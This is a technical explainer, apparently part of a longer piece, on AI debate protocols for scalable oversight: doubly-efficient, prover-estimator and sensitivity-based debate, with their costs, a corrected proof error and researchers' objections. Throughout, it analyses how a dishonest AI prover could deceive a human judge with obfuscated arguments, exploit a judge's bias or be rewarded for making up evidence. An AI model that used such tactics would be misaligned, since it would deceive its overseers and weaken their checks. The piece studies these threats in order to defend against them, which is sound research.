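Whether K is small depends on the question. Suppose 100 people would all certainly answer "no", and then each gets a 1% chance of answering "yes" by mistake. The average share of "yes" answers rises only from 0 to 1%. But if the procedure checks whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, the probability that its result is "yes" jumps from 0 to about 43%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same contrast, and argue that it is hardly meaningful to compute a result that one person's error can reverse.

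Under this condition, the honest player wins with a probability of at least three fifths, again even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The honest player's work is of order K² T log T. The number of human judgments is of order K², so it stays fixed if K does as procedures get longer. The method reduces the judge's work only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T, and in the worst case K can grow in proportion to T.

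### A constant of 20 million

A number that doesn't grow can still be very large. When a challenger aborts, the judge in the published protocol collects 192 × d² × log 100 human answers, where d is 150K rounded up and the logarithm is the natural one. For K = 1, this gives

192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The number is so large because the protocol needs very precise probabilities. With K = 1, the prover loses if the poll result differs from the prover's figure by 1/600 or more. A prover who said 75% in the caffeine review would lose unless the poll result fell between about 74.83% and 75.17%. There aren't 20 million people qualified to judge the methods of a caffeine trial. With K = 10, the judge would need about 2 billion answers.

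If a procedure calls for fewer than 20 million human judgments, having people answer every question in it would take less human effort than running the debate. Few reviews or legal contracts need anywhere near that many. The version of debate for predictable human answers needs only one human judgment.

The published constants are loose, however. The proof uses a general bound on polling error, and Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, would give the same accuracy with about 3.3 million answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, using somewhat different constants, and they advise readers to trust those. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, which describes the Lean proof, explains that it covers correctness and counts only questions to the human-judgment oracle as work. The theorem is therefore well supported, but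 the 19.9 million figure is best read as an indication of how far the published protocol is from practical use.

Being nearly certain about a single output would require even more answers. If the honest player won exactly 60% of the time, it would take about 130 independent games for the majority verdict to be right 99% of the time. At 20 million answers per game, that is up to 2.6 billion answers.

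The honest players also have to work hard. With K = 1, in the proof they estimate each human probability to within about one part in 1,200, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. For a procedure of a million steps, they do this by drawing about 80 million simulated human answers per step. A model produces these answers, so no person has to. A model might also be able to state a good probability directly, but it would need to be just as precise about how human opinion splits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may overestimate how well AI systems can simulate people. They leave open whether the players could work with an approximate model of human judgment, and what happens if people answer some questions wrongly.

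### The price of writing everything down

Defending a true answer should take little more work than finding it. Doubly-efficient debate nearly meets this standard, as long as the prover would have used the written procedure to find the answer anyway. The prover should also have to write out detail only where the challenger disputes something, and doubly-efficient debate clearly fails to meet this second standard. In the caffeine review, the prover has to give its reasons for including or excluding every study, although the outcome of the debate may depend on just one of them.

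Writing out a complete record may be worthwhile for a procedure of moderate length. The extra writing uses computer time, but nobody has to read most of it, and the challenger can search the whole record for errors. It is less worthwhile when a model can reach an answer in far fewer steps than it would need to justify that answer to a person.

A follow-up post from 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, discusses this problem. In principle, one can always break a model's computation into steps that a person can judge, because both the model and the person are computing. On a standard assumption in computer science, the broken-down version is only polynomially longer, but that may still be much too long. If the length grows as the cube, 1,000 steps for the model become a billion steps for a person.

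Knowledge that a model has learned from examples may be especially hard to write out. Barnes gave Filan the example of a debater who believes that energy is the best approach to a certain physics problem, simply because it has worked on many earlier problems. To prove this, the debater would have to go back through those problems, but a trained model doesn't keep a record of how well each habit worked on each piece of its training data. In the extreme case, discussed in the 2024 post, the full justification is about as long as the entire training dataset.

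### Expanding only the disputed step

The natural remedy is to write out less. Suppose a model's own argument has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person would take another 1,000. Writing out every justification takes a million steps. If the prover first writes only its own 1,000 steps and then expands the one that the challenger disputes, it writes 2,000. With a third level of the same size, it writes 3,000 steps instead of a billion. This version would pass the test of giving detail only where there is a dispute.

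But it also brings obfuscated arguments back. The challenger must pick one of the 1,000 top-level steps before anyone has expanded them. In the factoring example, those steps are the claims about intervals, and neither player knows which one is false. An honest challenger would have to expand all of them to be sure of finding the flaw, which again means a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* concludes that even the two-level version doesn't work.

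The post suggests testing whether the prover can answer the kind of question its argument relies on. For factoring, the challenger could multiply two large primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the prover which intervals contain a factor of the product. If the copy answers wrongly, the challenger can reveal the factor and win. These planted questions, which the post calls trapdoor instances, help only if the challenger can produce them with little computation and the prover cannot tell them apart from questions that arise naturally.

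For some problems, a challenger cannot plant a solution because finding even one is too hard. An example is finding an input for which a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, gives a fixed output. If the challenger can choose the output, planting a solution is easy because it can pick any input, compute the hash and set the result as the target. The researchers looked for a general condition that would separate the two cases, but the one they tried would have required the players to solve intractable problems.

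A reader who replied to the post suggested looking at the liar's difficulties instead. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many claims. This is easy with intervals of numbers, but in other subjects a liar may soon contradict itself. If researchers could recognise when such arguments are possible, they could still use debate in other cases. The reader proposed trying to construct an obfuscated argument against a correct primality test, to see whether anything prevents it.

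The post's side responded that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common. Whenever the task is to find the best option, the prover can offer the best one it has found so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. In most such cases, a challenger with more computation could find the better option, so one could check whether giving one side more resources changes the verdict. Factoring is harder because a challenger may search for a long time without getting any closer to a factor.

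Another reader asked why the prover couldn't answer every planted question with "I don't know". The researchers conceded the difficulty. Such an answer would count against the prover only if the planted question were known to be about as hard as the original, and they did not know a useful way to define similar difficulty. They said a different protocol with better properties was coming soon. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later published prover-estimator debate, in which the challenger assigns probabilities to the sub-claims and doesn't have to find the false one.

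## Can a challenger win by stating doubts instead of finding the flaw?

A code reviewer can be fairly sure that a change contains bugs without being able to point to one. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even the person who wrote it may not know where they are. In the earlier games that split claims step by step, a reviewer in this position had to guess where the flaw was and would usually lose.

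Prover-estimator debate lets the challenger express its doubts as numbers. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims, and the challenger estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then has to pick a sub-claim whose estimate it considers wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim until it reaches a claim small enough for a person to judge.

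### One round with numbers

Suppose the prover claims that a statistical assumption in a social science paper is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this if at least three of five published studies support the assumption. In fact the first four support it and the fifth does not, and the prover knows this. The debate has three rounds of splitting, after which a person judges one small claim. The prover says that the assumption is justified, and the challenger puts the probability at 50%. The first round then runs as follows:

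1. The prover says that 50% is too low and presents five sub-claims, one for each study.
2. The challenger gives a probability to every combination of answers. It puts 60% on the correct combination. It spreads the other 40% evenly over the six combinations in which two of the first four studies also fail to support the assumption. Each of those four studies therefore has an 80% chance of supporting it, and the fifth has no chance.
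3. A random draw picks one combination according to these probabilities, and the majority rule turns it into a verdict on the assumption. The verdict is "justified" 60% of the time.
4. The prover receives or pays an amount that depends on how this verdict compares with the challenger's earlier 50%.
5. The prover picks the first study and says that 80% is too low. The next round is about that study.

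Rewards in this round are multiplied by 1/8. If the verdict is "justified", the prover gains (1 − 0.5)/8, or 0.0625, and otherwise it loses the same amount. It gains 0.0125 on average, because the challenger's new estimates imply 60% and its old one was 50%. The challenger loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives an opening reward of 1/16 if its answer matches a random draw of "true" or "false" based on the challenger's first estimate. At 50%, that reward is worth about 0.031 on average.

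In this example, the multiplier doubles each round, from 1/8 to 1/4 to 1/2, and reaches 1 when a person judges the last claim. Without this growth, a dishonest challenger could shrink its error toward zero. Its first-round estimates were wrong by 40 percentage points about the assumption but by only 20 points about any single study. If the later claims split in the same way, it can be wrong by 10 points in the next round and then by 5, while keeping its estimates consistent with each other at every step.

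The doubling makes up for this, so the challenger gains nothing by putting off its admission of the truth. Suppose the challenger keeps its estimates consistent until the end, when a person confirms a claim to which it gave 95%. The prover then receives 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If the challenger had switched to the truth in the second round, its new estimates would have implied 100% for a study it had just put at 80%, and the prover would have received 0.2 × 1/4, which is also 0.05.

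The prover receives an average of about 0.094 over the whole debate. A challenger that said 100% at the start would have paid only the opening 1/16, or 0.0625, so stating a false doubt made the challenger pay more.

### How sensitive may an argument be?

The right growth rate depends on the stability of the argument, which the July 2026 revision of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues measures with a number, ρ (rho). It is the smallest number for which the following holds, however the challenger spreads its probability over the combinations of answers:

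error in the conclusion's probability ≤ ρ × largest error in any sub-claim's probability

A low ρ means small errors in the sub-claims can cause only small errors in the conclusion. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round, which is just enough to offset how fast a challenger can shrink its errors.

For a majority vote in which four of five sub-claims are true, ρ is 2. Suppose the challenger gives a 40% probability to the conclusion being false. The conclusion can be false only if at least two of the four true sub-claims have the wrong answer. The challenger's errors on those four sub-claims therefore add up to at least 80 percentage points, so at least one error is 20 points or more. The challenger in the example reached this limit exactly.

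The same reasoning gives ρ for other arguments with five sub-claims:

| Rule for accepting the conclusion | True sub-claims | Wrong answers needed to reverse it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five hold | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| At least three of five hold | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| At least three of five hold | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All five hold | 5 | 1 | 5 |

For more complicated rules, one can find ρ by linear programming. Li and colleagues point out that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used to study how many questions a checker must ask.

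Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for arguments that rest on human judgment. Scientists who combine the results of many studies often leave out one study at a time to check whether the conclusion still holds. In code review, a stable argument for a change would rest on enough tests that it doesn't depend on any single one.

### What the theorems promise

An honest argument must be stable, and the prover must be able to correctly answer the questions in the argument. Let A be the set of strategies available to the prover, such as all language models of a certain size. A decomposition is A-provable if a single strategy in A can correctly answer the original question and every sub-question, down to the pieces that a person judges. Both conditions may fail on a small share of questions.

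Theorem 6.1 of the paper has two parts. Here d is the number of rounds of splitting, and η (eta) is a small amount one can choose in advance.

- **Completeness:** If the decomposition is A-provable and has stability ρ, an honest prover can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however the challenger plays and however much computation it has.
- **Soundness:** For every prover strategy there is a challenger, of limited size relative to the prover, that holds the prover's average payoff to at most the share of questions it answers correctly divided by ρ^(d+1), plus η.

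In the example, ρ is 2 and d is 3, so an honest prover can secure 1/16. A prover that answers 30% of questions wrongly gets at most 0.7/16 plus η against a good challenger. If η is small, this is less than the honest prover can secure.

Soundness requires neither stability nor provability. The limit on a liar's payoff holds however delicate the liar's argument is, even if nobody can evaluate its sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for the game to be useful, not for it to be safe.

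Theorem 6.2 uses the two limits to bound how often the prover is correct in equilibrium. Suppose the prover commits to a strategy first and the challenger responds nearly as well as it can. If honest arguments with both properties exist for almost all questions, then in every such Stackelberg equilibrium the prover answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions correctly. This result requires η to be at most about ε/ρ^(d+1). In the later dominant-strategy protocol of Li and colleagues, the order of commitment doesn't matter.

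Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that the prover's average payoff shows whether training has worked. In the example, a payoff near 1/16 would indicate success. This works only if the challenger has learned to respond well, because a prover can also get a high payoff by lying to a weak challenger.

### Why a hidden flaw earns the liar little

Stating doubts helps the challenger in the factoring example, where a dishonest prover makes 1,000 claims about intervals and neither player knows which one is false.

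After running a primality test, the challenger assigns a probability of 0% to the main claim that the number is prime. It assigns 99.9% to each of the 1,000 sub-claims, assuming that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent because the main claim is false in every combination of true and false sub-claims that the challenger considers possible.

The prover now has to say which estimate is wrong. If it picks an interval at random and says that 99.9% is too low, it is right 999 times in 1,000 and gains 0.001 each time, before the multiplier. In the remaining case it loses 0.999. Its average gain is therefore zero, and the same is true if it says the estimate is too high. A prover can do better only if it has some information about where the factor is.

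A liar could choose sub-claims with more structure than this, so the challenger can't always divide its doubt evenly. In general it needs estimates that the prover cannot tell from the truth, a property that computer scientists call outcome indistinguishability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a challenger can have such estimates without being able to solve the sub-problems. Their argument builds the challenger for one round step by step:

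1. Fix the prover's strategy, and start with a challenger that gives every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test that separates the challenger's estimates from the true answers. A test is a short computation that may consult the prover's strategy. For example, the sub-claims that the prover would choose to pursue might be true 80% of the time, while the challenger gives them 50%.
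3. If a test finds an average gap of at least δ (delta), shift the estimates in the direction that reduces it, and look for another test.
4. Stop when no test finds a gap that large.

The starting estimates are a limited distance from the truth, and the shifts bring them closer. With q sub-claims there are 2^q combinations of answers, and the search ends after on the order of 2^q/δ² shifts. The finished challenger applies these shifts one after another. Each shift can use the prover's strategy, so the challenger doesn't need to know more than the prover does.

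The prover's reward is a test of this kind. If the prover could gain much more than δ in a round by betting on the challenger's errors, that bet would have distinguished the estimates from the truth, and the search would have continued. So the prover can earn very little after the opening payment, which it earns only to the extent that its answers agree with the challenger's estimates.

These gaps are averages over many questions, so the challenger's estimate may be far too high on one question and far too low on another, as long as the prover can't tell which is which.

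Nobody can carry out this search, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because it compares the estimates with true answers that nobody has. The proof shows that a good challenger exists, but training would have to find it another way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the game, and the models did not reach the honest equilibrium.

### An error in the first version

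The first version of the paper, from June 2025, carried the challenger's estimates from one round to the next in a flawed way. The challenger estimated the sub-claims in order, and a random draw settled the answer to each one before the challenger estimated the next. If the prover then chose the fifth sub-claim, for example, the challenger had to defend an estimate it had made in light of the first four drawn answers, any of which could be wrong.

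Suppose exactly one of five sub-claims is false and nobody knows which. The challenger gives the first an 80% chance of being true. If the draw comes up "true", it gives the second 75%, because one of the remaining four must be false. If the draws keep coming up "true", its estimates fall to 67%, 50% and finally 0%, which happens in one debate out of five. But the fifth sub-claim still has an 80% chance of being true. The prover can choose it, say that 0% is too low, and gain 0.8 on average before the multiplier, even though it knows nothing about the flaw. The challenger constructed in the original proof would lose this way no matter how much computation it used.

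The revision defines stability by each sub-claim's overall probability, before any draws. In the example that probability is 80% for all five, and the prover's easy gain disappears.

The old definition used two numbers, ε and ρ, with ρ less than 1. If every estimate was within ε of the truth, regardless of the earlier draws, the conclusion had to be within ρε, so it had to be more reliable than the sub-claims. The revised ρ can be greater than 1, as in the four-of-five example. The rewards also grow more slowly than under the old rule, where they grew by a factor of 80 each round when ε was 0.1 and ρ was one half.

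The correction made the guarantees somewhat weaker. The limit on the share of wrong answers rose from 4ε to 5ε, and the limit on the challenger's size now contains a factor of 2^(3q) instead of 2^(2q).

### Is the challenger's effort really comparable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the honest challenger's effort as comparable to its opponent's. The theorem makes this precise by limiting the challenger to a circuit whose size is of order

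q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question in bits. Each gate of the circuit may consult the prover's strategy once. For a fixed number of sub-claims, rounds and errors, the size grows only in proportion to the length of the question, however hard the sub-problems are.

The fixed part is enormous, however. Take the example again, with five sub-claims per split, three rounds and ρ equal to 2, and suppose the prover may be wrong on 10% of questions. Honesty pays 1/16, so a prover that is wrong that often gives up 0.1/16, or 0.00625. If η is no larger than that, the formula gives

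5 × 2^15 × 3² / 0.00625² ≈ 3.8 × 10^10

gates for each bit of the question. Even this is too favourable. Theorem 6.2 also has to allow for imperfect play and for questions without a suitable argument, which is why its limit is 5ε. Keeping the error below 10% then requires an ε of 0.02, and the figure rises to about 9.4 × 10^11. For a question of 1,000 bits, that comes to nearly a million billion gates.

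The tree of sub-claims in this example has only 125 leaves, each simple enough for a person to judge, so a challenger could expand the whole tree and check every leaf with far less work. Using the first version's smaller factor would give about 1.2 × 10^9 gates per bit on the favourable assumption, which doesn't change the comparison.

An upper bound of this kind shows that a challenger of the stated size is enough, but a smaller one might also work. In the factoring example, the challenger only had to run a primality test and divide one by 1,000. A trained model may also be good at identifying doubtful sub-claims without anything like the circuit in the proof. The formula also omits a constant factor, so the figures indicate a rough scale at best. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether there is a matching lower bound on the challenger's size.

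The bound eventually falls below the number of leaves, because the number of leaves grows by a factor of 5 with each level while the bound grows by a factor of only slightly more than 4. With the favourable figure, and leaving out n, this happens at about 124 levels, when the tree would have more than 10^86 leaves. So for arguments of any realistic size, the theorem gives no reason to think that refuting a lie takes as little work as telling it.

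The savings in writing and human judgment are much clearer. In the three-round example, the prover writes 15 of the 155 sub-claims in the full tree, and a person judges one leaf.

### True arguments that the game rejects

The estimates that defeat an obfuscated argument can also defeat a true one. Suppose the number is prime and an honest prover makes the same 1,000 claims about intervals, all of them true. A dishonest challenger can give the main claim 0% and each sub-claim 99.9%, as before. If the rewards double each round, the prover gets nothing from the opening reward or the consistency check, and 0.001 when a person confirms the interval it picked. It would have received 0.25 with an honest challenger.

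The argument fails because a single false sub-claim would overturn it, which makes its ρ 1,000. The designer could protect the honest prover by making the rewards grow a thousandfold in each round. But with one round of splitting, the guaranteed payoff for honesty would fall to one millionth, and the challenger would need estimates precise enough that their errors don't erase a difference that small. Any proof in which every step matters has the same problem. If all q sub-claims must hold at every level, ρ equals q, and the game takes no less work than searching the whole tree.

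In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on the safety case sketch for debate, asked whether her concern was that the refutation is inefficient in practice, because the proof shows only that a small enough challenger exists.

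Barnes answered that her main concern was completeness. The game doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She had never doubted that ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated would stop liars, but the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look similar. Irving agreed with her initial assessment, and according to the post, the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

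Barnes also observed that the stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. That was true of the 2025 definition. The revised definition allows such arguments, but they have a high ρ, so defending them still takes a lot of resources.

### How common are stable arguments?

Brown-Cohen and Irving point to independent evidence as one source of stable arguments. If every judgment at the bottom of an argument rests on enough independent pieces of evidence, a majority vote can replace each judgment. John von Neumann used the same idea to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Five independent reports that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 94% of the time.

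If all five reports rely on the same faulty dataset, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding more reports that use it won't help. The game doesn't check whether evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this affects safety as well as usefulness, because the vote may produce a wrong answer that looks stable. The judge would need another way to know how the pieces of evidence are related.

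Barnes hoped that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because liars find them hard to construct for most claims or because there is usually a compact, stable argument for anything the players know. The honest players in her experiments may also have used poor tactics and could have relied more on separate lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. She also hoped for a protocol that could recognise when the players would be able to locate a flaw in an argument if there was one.

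Pfau proposed a way to test how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses another theorem, while the judge cannot see the proof. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this setup. Irving said his team hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets to look for obfuscated arguments, because most earlier experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-trained judges and aim for very high reliability, not just a statistically significant improvement over a baseline.

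### What the challenger has to know

The proof also assumes that the challenger can draw on everything the prover knows. A reader asked what would happen if the prover knew where the flaw was and the challenger didn't. Irving replied that the paper gives both players the same heuristics, as when both are copies of one model. He added that a challenger who can see the prover's reasoning or context should be hard to deceive, but accepted that the guarantee fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model.

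Another reader, Charlie Steiner, raised the case of judges with a consistent bias, such as a tendency to believe positive-sounding claims. The prover chooses how to word the sub-claims and which one to pursue, so it could steer the debate to a claim that the judge will get wrong. The challenger then loses the ruling if it gives the true probability, but its estimates may contradict each other if it predicts the biased ruling instead. Irving conceded that this is a big issue. Such a bias could make the conclusion wrong even if people judged every leaf of the tree, so no way of choosing leaves would fix it. He was particularly worried about organisations that plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, since people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

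## How little work can such a game require?

The guarantee against lying in prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still believed this limitation was unavoidable. In October, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same stable arguments and gives a guarantee for each question. Three of the protocol's four designers had found and fixed the error in the prover-estimator proof.

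The game runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question.
2. It splits its claim into q sub-claims and marks each one true or false. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as a majority vote, must turn these marks into the prover's answer. Otherwise the prover loses.
3. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to wrong marks. If the result is above a limit, ρ, the prover loses at once. This is arithmetic, so no person has to rule on it.
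4. If the result is within the limit, the challenger draws one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat with that sub-claim.
5. After d rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim. The prover wins if the person agrees with its mark.

The challenger only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, which it can calculate from the rule and the prover's marks. It never has to work out whether a sub-claim is true, or even how likely it is.

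### Two majorities

Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that a statistical assumption is justified, which everyone will accept if most published papers support it. Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the papers do. If at most half do, the prover has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting the assumption. That is at least a quarter of the papers it counted as supporting, because 1/6 divided by 2/3 is 1/4. A challenger that randomly picks one of the papers the prover counted as supporting therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one that was wrongly counted, however many papers there are.

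Now suppose the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. A single miscounted paper would overturn the majority, so the challenger would have to check all 50. Checking one at random might find the miscounted paper only one time in 50. If the limit is 4, the challenger wins by pointing out how delicate the claim is, even if all 50 papers do support the assumption. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, as did the designers of prover-estimator debate.

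### Where the probabilities come from

Complexity theorists call the number in step 3 fractional block sensitivity. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all the marks in the set would reverse the conclusion.

For example, suppose everyone accepts a finding if the data are genuine and at least two of three separate analyses support it. The prover marks all four sub-claims true. The smallest sensitive blocks are the data alone and each of the three pairs of analyses.

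The definition uses a linear program, which makes a sum as large or as small as possible while keeping other sums within fixed limits. It gives every sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more:

maximise the sum of all w_B, where the blocks containing any one sub-claim weigh at most 1 in total

The largest possible sum is the fractional block sensitivity. In the example, the data block gets a weight of 1 and each of the three pairs of analyses gets 1/2, for a total of 2.5. This is the largest sum because each analysis belongs to two pairs, whose weights already add up to the limit of 1.

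Every linear program has a partner, its dual. In this case the dual gives a weight t_i of zero or more to each sub-claim instead of each block:

minimise the sum of all t_i, where the sub-claims in any one sensitive block weigh at least 1 in total

The data get weight 1 and each analysis gets 1/2, so the sum is again 2.5. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing blocks and the second as hitting them, and explains that the two programs always have the same best sum.

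The challenger turns the dual weights into probabilities by dividing each by their total, so it picks the data 40% of the time and each analysis 20% of the time. A prover that defends a false finding must have lied about the data or about at least two analyses, and either way the challenger has at least a 40% chance of picking a lie. If it chose evenly among the four sub-claims, it would catch a lie about the data only 25% of the time.

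### The chance of catching a lie

Suppose the prover's answer is false. The rule produces the true answer when every mark is right, so correcting the prover's wrong marks would reverse the conclusion. The wrongly marked sub-claims therefore form a sensitive block. In the dual, every sensitive block weighs at least 1 and the total weight is at most ρ, so the challenger picks a wrongly marked sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ.

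If it does, the next round starts from another false answer and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, a person faces a false mark and rules against the prover. This gives

chance of catching a false answer in one run ≥ ρ^(−d)

The bound holds for a prover with unlimited computing power, and nothing the prover remembers from earlier runs can lower it.

With three rounds of majority votes in which four of five sub-claims are true, ρ is 2 and each run has at least a 1 in 8 chance of catching a liar. An honest prover with a stable argument wins every run, so one loss is enough to reject an answer. Running the game 35 times catches a liar at least 99% of the time, since the chance of surviving every run is at most (7/8)^35, or about 0.9%. The full tree of sub-claims has 125 leaves.

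### Who pays for the repeated runs?

Every participant does. An honest prover has to split a claim and answer all the resulting sub-claims in each round. The challenger solves one linear program per round, and a person judges one leaf at the end of each run. In the example, this adds up as follows:

| | One run | 35 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-claims the prover writes and marks | 15 | 525 |
| Linear programs the challenger solves | 3 | 105 |
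| Leaves a person judges | 1 | 35 |

Li and colleagues describe the repetition as a matter of computation, but the human judgments would probably be more expensive. The prover can reduce its own work by reusing answers from earlier runs, since the full tree has only 155 sub-claims.

The challenger has the easiest job. With five sub-claims, its program has five unknowns and at most 31 sensitive blocks. In the prover-estimator proof, the challenger could use tens of billions of gates per bit of the question for an argument of the same size. Arguments with many sub-claims could be harder, because 99 sub-claims have about 6 × 10^29 possible blocks. For a simple majority vote, though, a short formula replaces the program.

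The game isn't worth playing on a tree as small as this one. Three confirmed sub-claims settle a vote among five, so a person who checks three at every level can be certain of the answer after 27 judgments. The game saves work when each claim rests on many sub-claims. If the prover counts 66 of 99 papers in favour at each of three levels, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, and about 268 runs give a 99% chance of detection. Certainty would take 50³ = 125,000 judgments, and the whole tree has 970,299 leaves.

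The table leaves out the human work of confirming that the sub-claims, combined by the agreed rule, settle the claim above them. Li and colleagues assume this is easy, and let the rule reject any split that is hard to verify.

They also assume that the person never misjudges a leaf. If that person wrongly ruled against the prover 1% of the time, an honest prover would have about a 30% chance of losing at least one of its 35 runs. A liar loses at least one run in eight on average, so the user could allow an occasional loss, but would then need more runs to tell a liar from an honest prover.

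Training doesn't require repeating the game on the same question. A liar loses at least an eighth of its games and an honest prover loses none, so the difference shows up over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made a similar calculation for prover-estimator debate, where training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, compared with q^d if a challenger picks sub-claims uniformly at random. In the example, that is 8 debates rather than 125.

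### A guarantee for each question

An honest prover with a stable argument can't improve on its strategy, because it already wins every run whatever the challenger does. The challenger's calculation uses only the rule and the prover's marks, so the challenger doesn't need to know the prover's habits.

The 1 in 8 chance also holds for every question, so someone checking one code change can raise that chance as far as needed with more runs. A guarantee that holds only on average may not cover that change.

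Honesty is only approximately a dominant strategy for the challenger, and only after many runs. In a single run, a challenger that happened to know which sub-claim was false would do better by picking it than by drawing one at random.

### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that any checker must ask the human-judgment oracle on the order of ρ^d questions. To make the result as strong as possible, they treat an honest challenger and the judge as one checker that sees the entire tree, can talk to the prover as much as it likes, and can choose each question based on earlier answers.

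Suppose a claim holds only if all of 1,000 sub-claims hold, and the checker has time for ten questions. Its chances of asking about each sub-claim add up to at most ten, so at least one sub-claim has a 1% chance or less of being asked about. An adversary can put the only flaw in that sub-claim. Unless the checker asks about it, everything the checker sees is the same as if the claim were true.

The general proof replaces the single sub-claim with a sensitive block of leaves. If every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, the whole tree has at least ρ^d. The weights in the first linear program then show that, for any checker with m questions, there is some block it looks inside with probability at most m/ρ^d. A checker therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions to keep its chance of error below ε whether or not the leaves in that block are false.

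In the example with ρ = 2 and three rounds, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least eight questions. The protocol uses 35. It is optimal in how the number of questions grows with ρ and d, but not in the exact number. Li and colleagues call the protocol instance-optimal because the bound applies to each tree, not only to the hardest trees of a given size.

Li and colleagues note that the dual program is essentially randomized certificate complexity. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) defines this as the smallest number of queries a randomized checker needs on average.

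The bound does not contradict the games in which a judge reads only 23 bits or puts a single question to a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the players unlimited computing power when they counted those bits. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate could also reduce the human share to one judgment for the trees considered here, but it would take time of order q^d.

The bound counts the challenger's questions together with the judge's, so it doesn't determine how many a person must answer. A challenger that predicts human judgments well could test the sampled leaves itself and show the person only one leaf it expects them to reject. The person would then judge one leaf instead of 35, but the result would depend on how accurate the challenger's predictions are.

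### If human judgment is not a black box

The proof assumes that human answers could follow any pattern, so the adversary can change the answers in one neglected block without changing any others. The leaves must also contain different questions, because a single answer would settle them all if they were the same.

Real judgments are more regular than this. A person who rejects one study for having no control group will probably reject the next such study too. A checker that could rely on such regularities might need fewer questions.

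Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, make the very strong assumption that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. One question to the oracle is then enough, even for a delicate argument, and the method needs no challenger. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions to the oracle and another that encodes the answers, and proves that these answers lead to its conclusion. The judge then compares the second polynomial with the oracle at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points, so if there are 2^128 points to choose from, this comparison will almost certainly expose even one false answer.

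Nobody has shown that human judgment has this form. A random point also usually wouldn't correspond to a real question, so a person couldn't supply the value there. Chen and colleagues also consider databases, which a standard construction turns into suitable polynomials. They present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could fully open the black box, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help. They also suggest that a protocol might use the challenger's own ability to solve problems, perhaps by exploiting the limits on what the prover can compute. Their protocol uses neither of these ideas.

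### True claims that lose

Like prover-estimator debate, the game rejects true claims that have only sensitive arguments, such as proofs that need every step. Claims that something is absent are also often hard to defend. If a prover claims that none of a program's 1,000 functions leaks passwords and supports this with one sub-claim per function, ρ is 1,000. The opposite claim, that some function leaks passwords, has a ρ of 1 if the prover marks a single function as leaky, because the claim then depends only on that function and the challenger knows to check it. One answer to a question can therefore be easy to defend while the opposite answer is nearly impossible to defend.

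A designer can accept more arguments by raising the limit, but the number of runs needed grows quickly. With three rounds and a limit of 10 instead of 2, 99% detection takes about 4,600 runs.

Honesty is also no longer the best strategy for a prover whose true claim has no stable argument. In the 50-of-99 case, an honest prover loses every time. If it falsely counted another 16 papers in favour, it would pass the sensitivity check, and the challenger would pick one of those 16 in only about a quarter of runs. The conclusion would still be true, but training on single runs would reward the prover for making up evidence.

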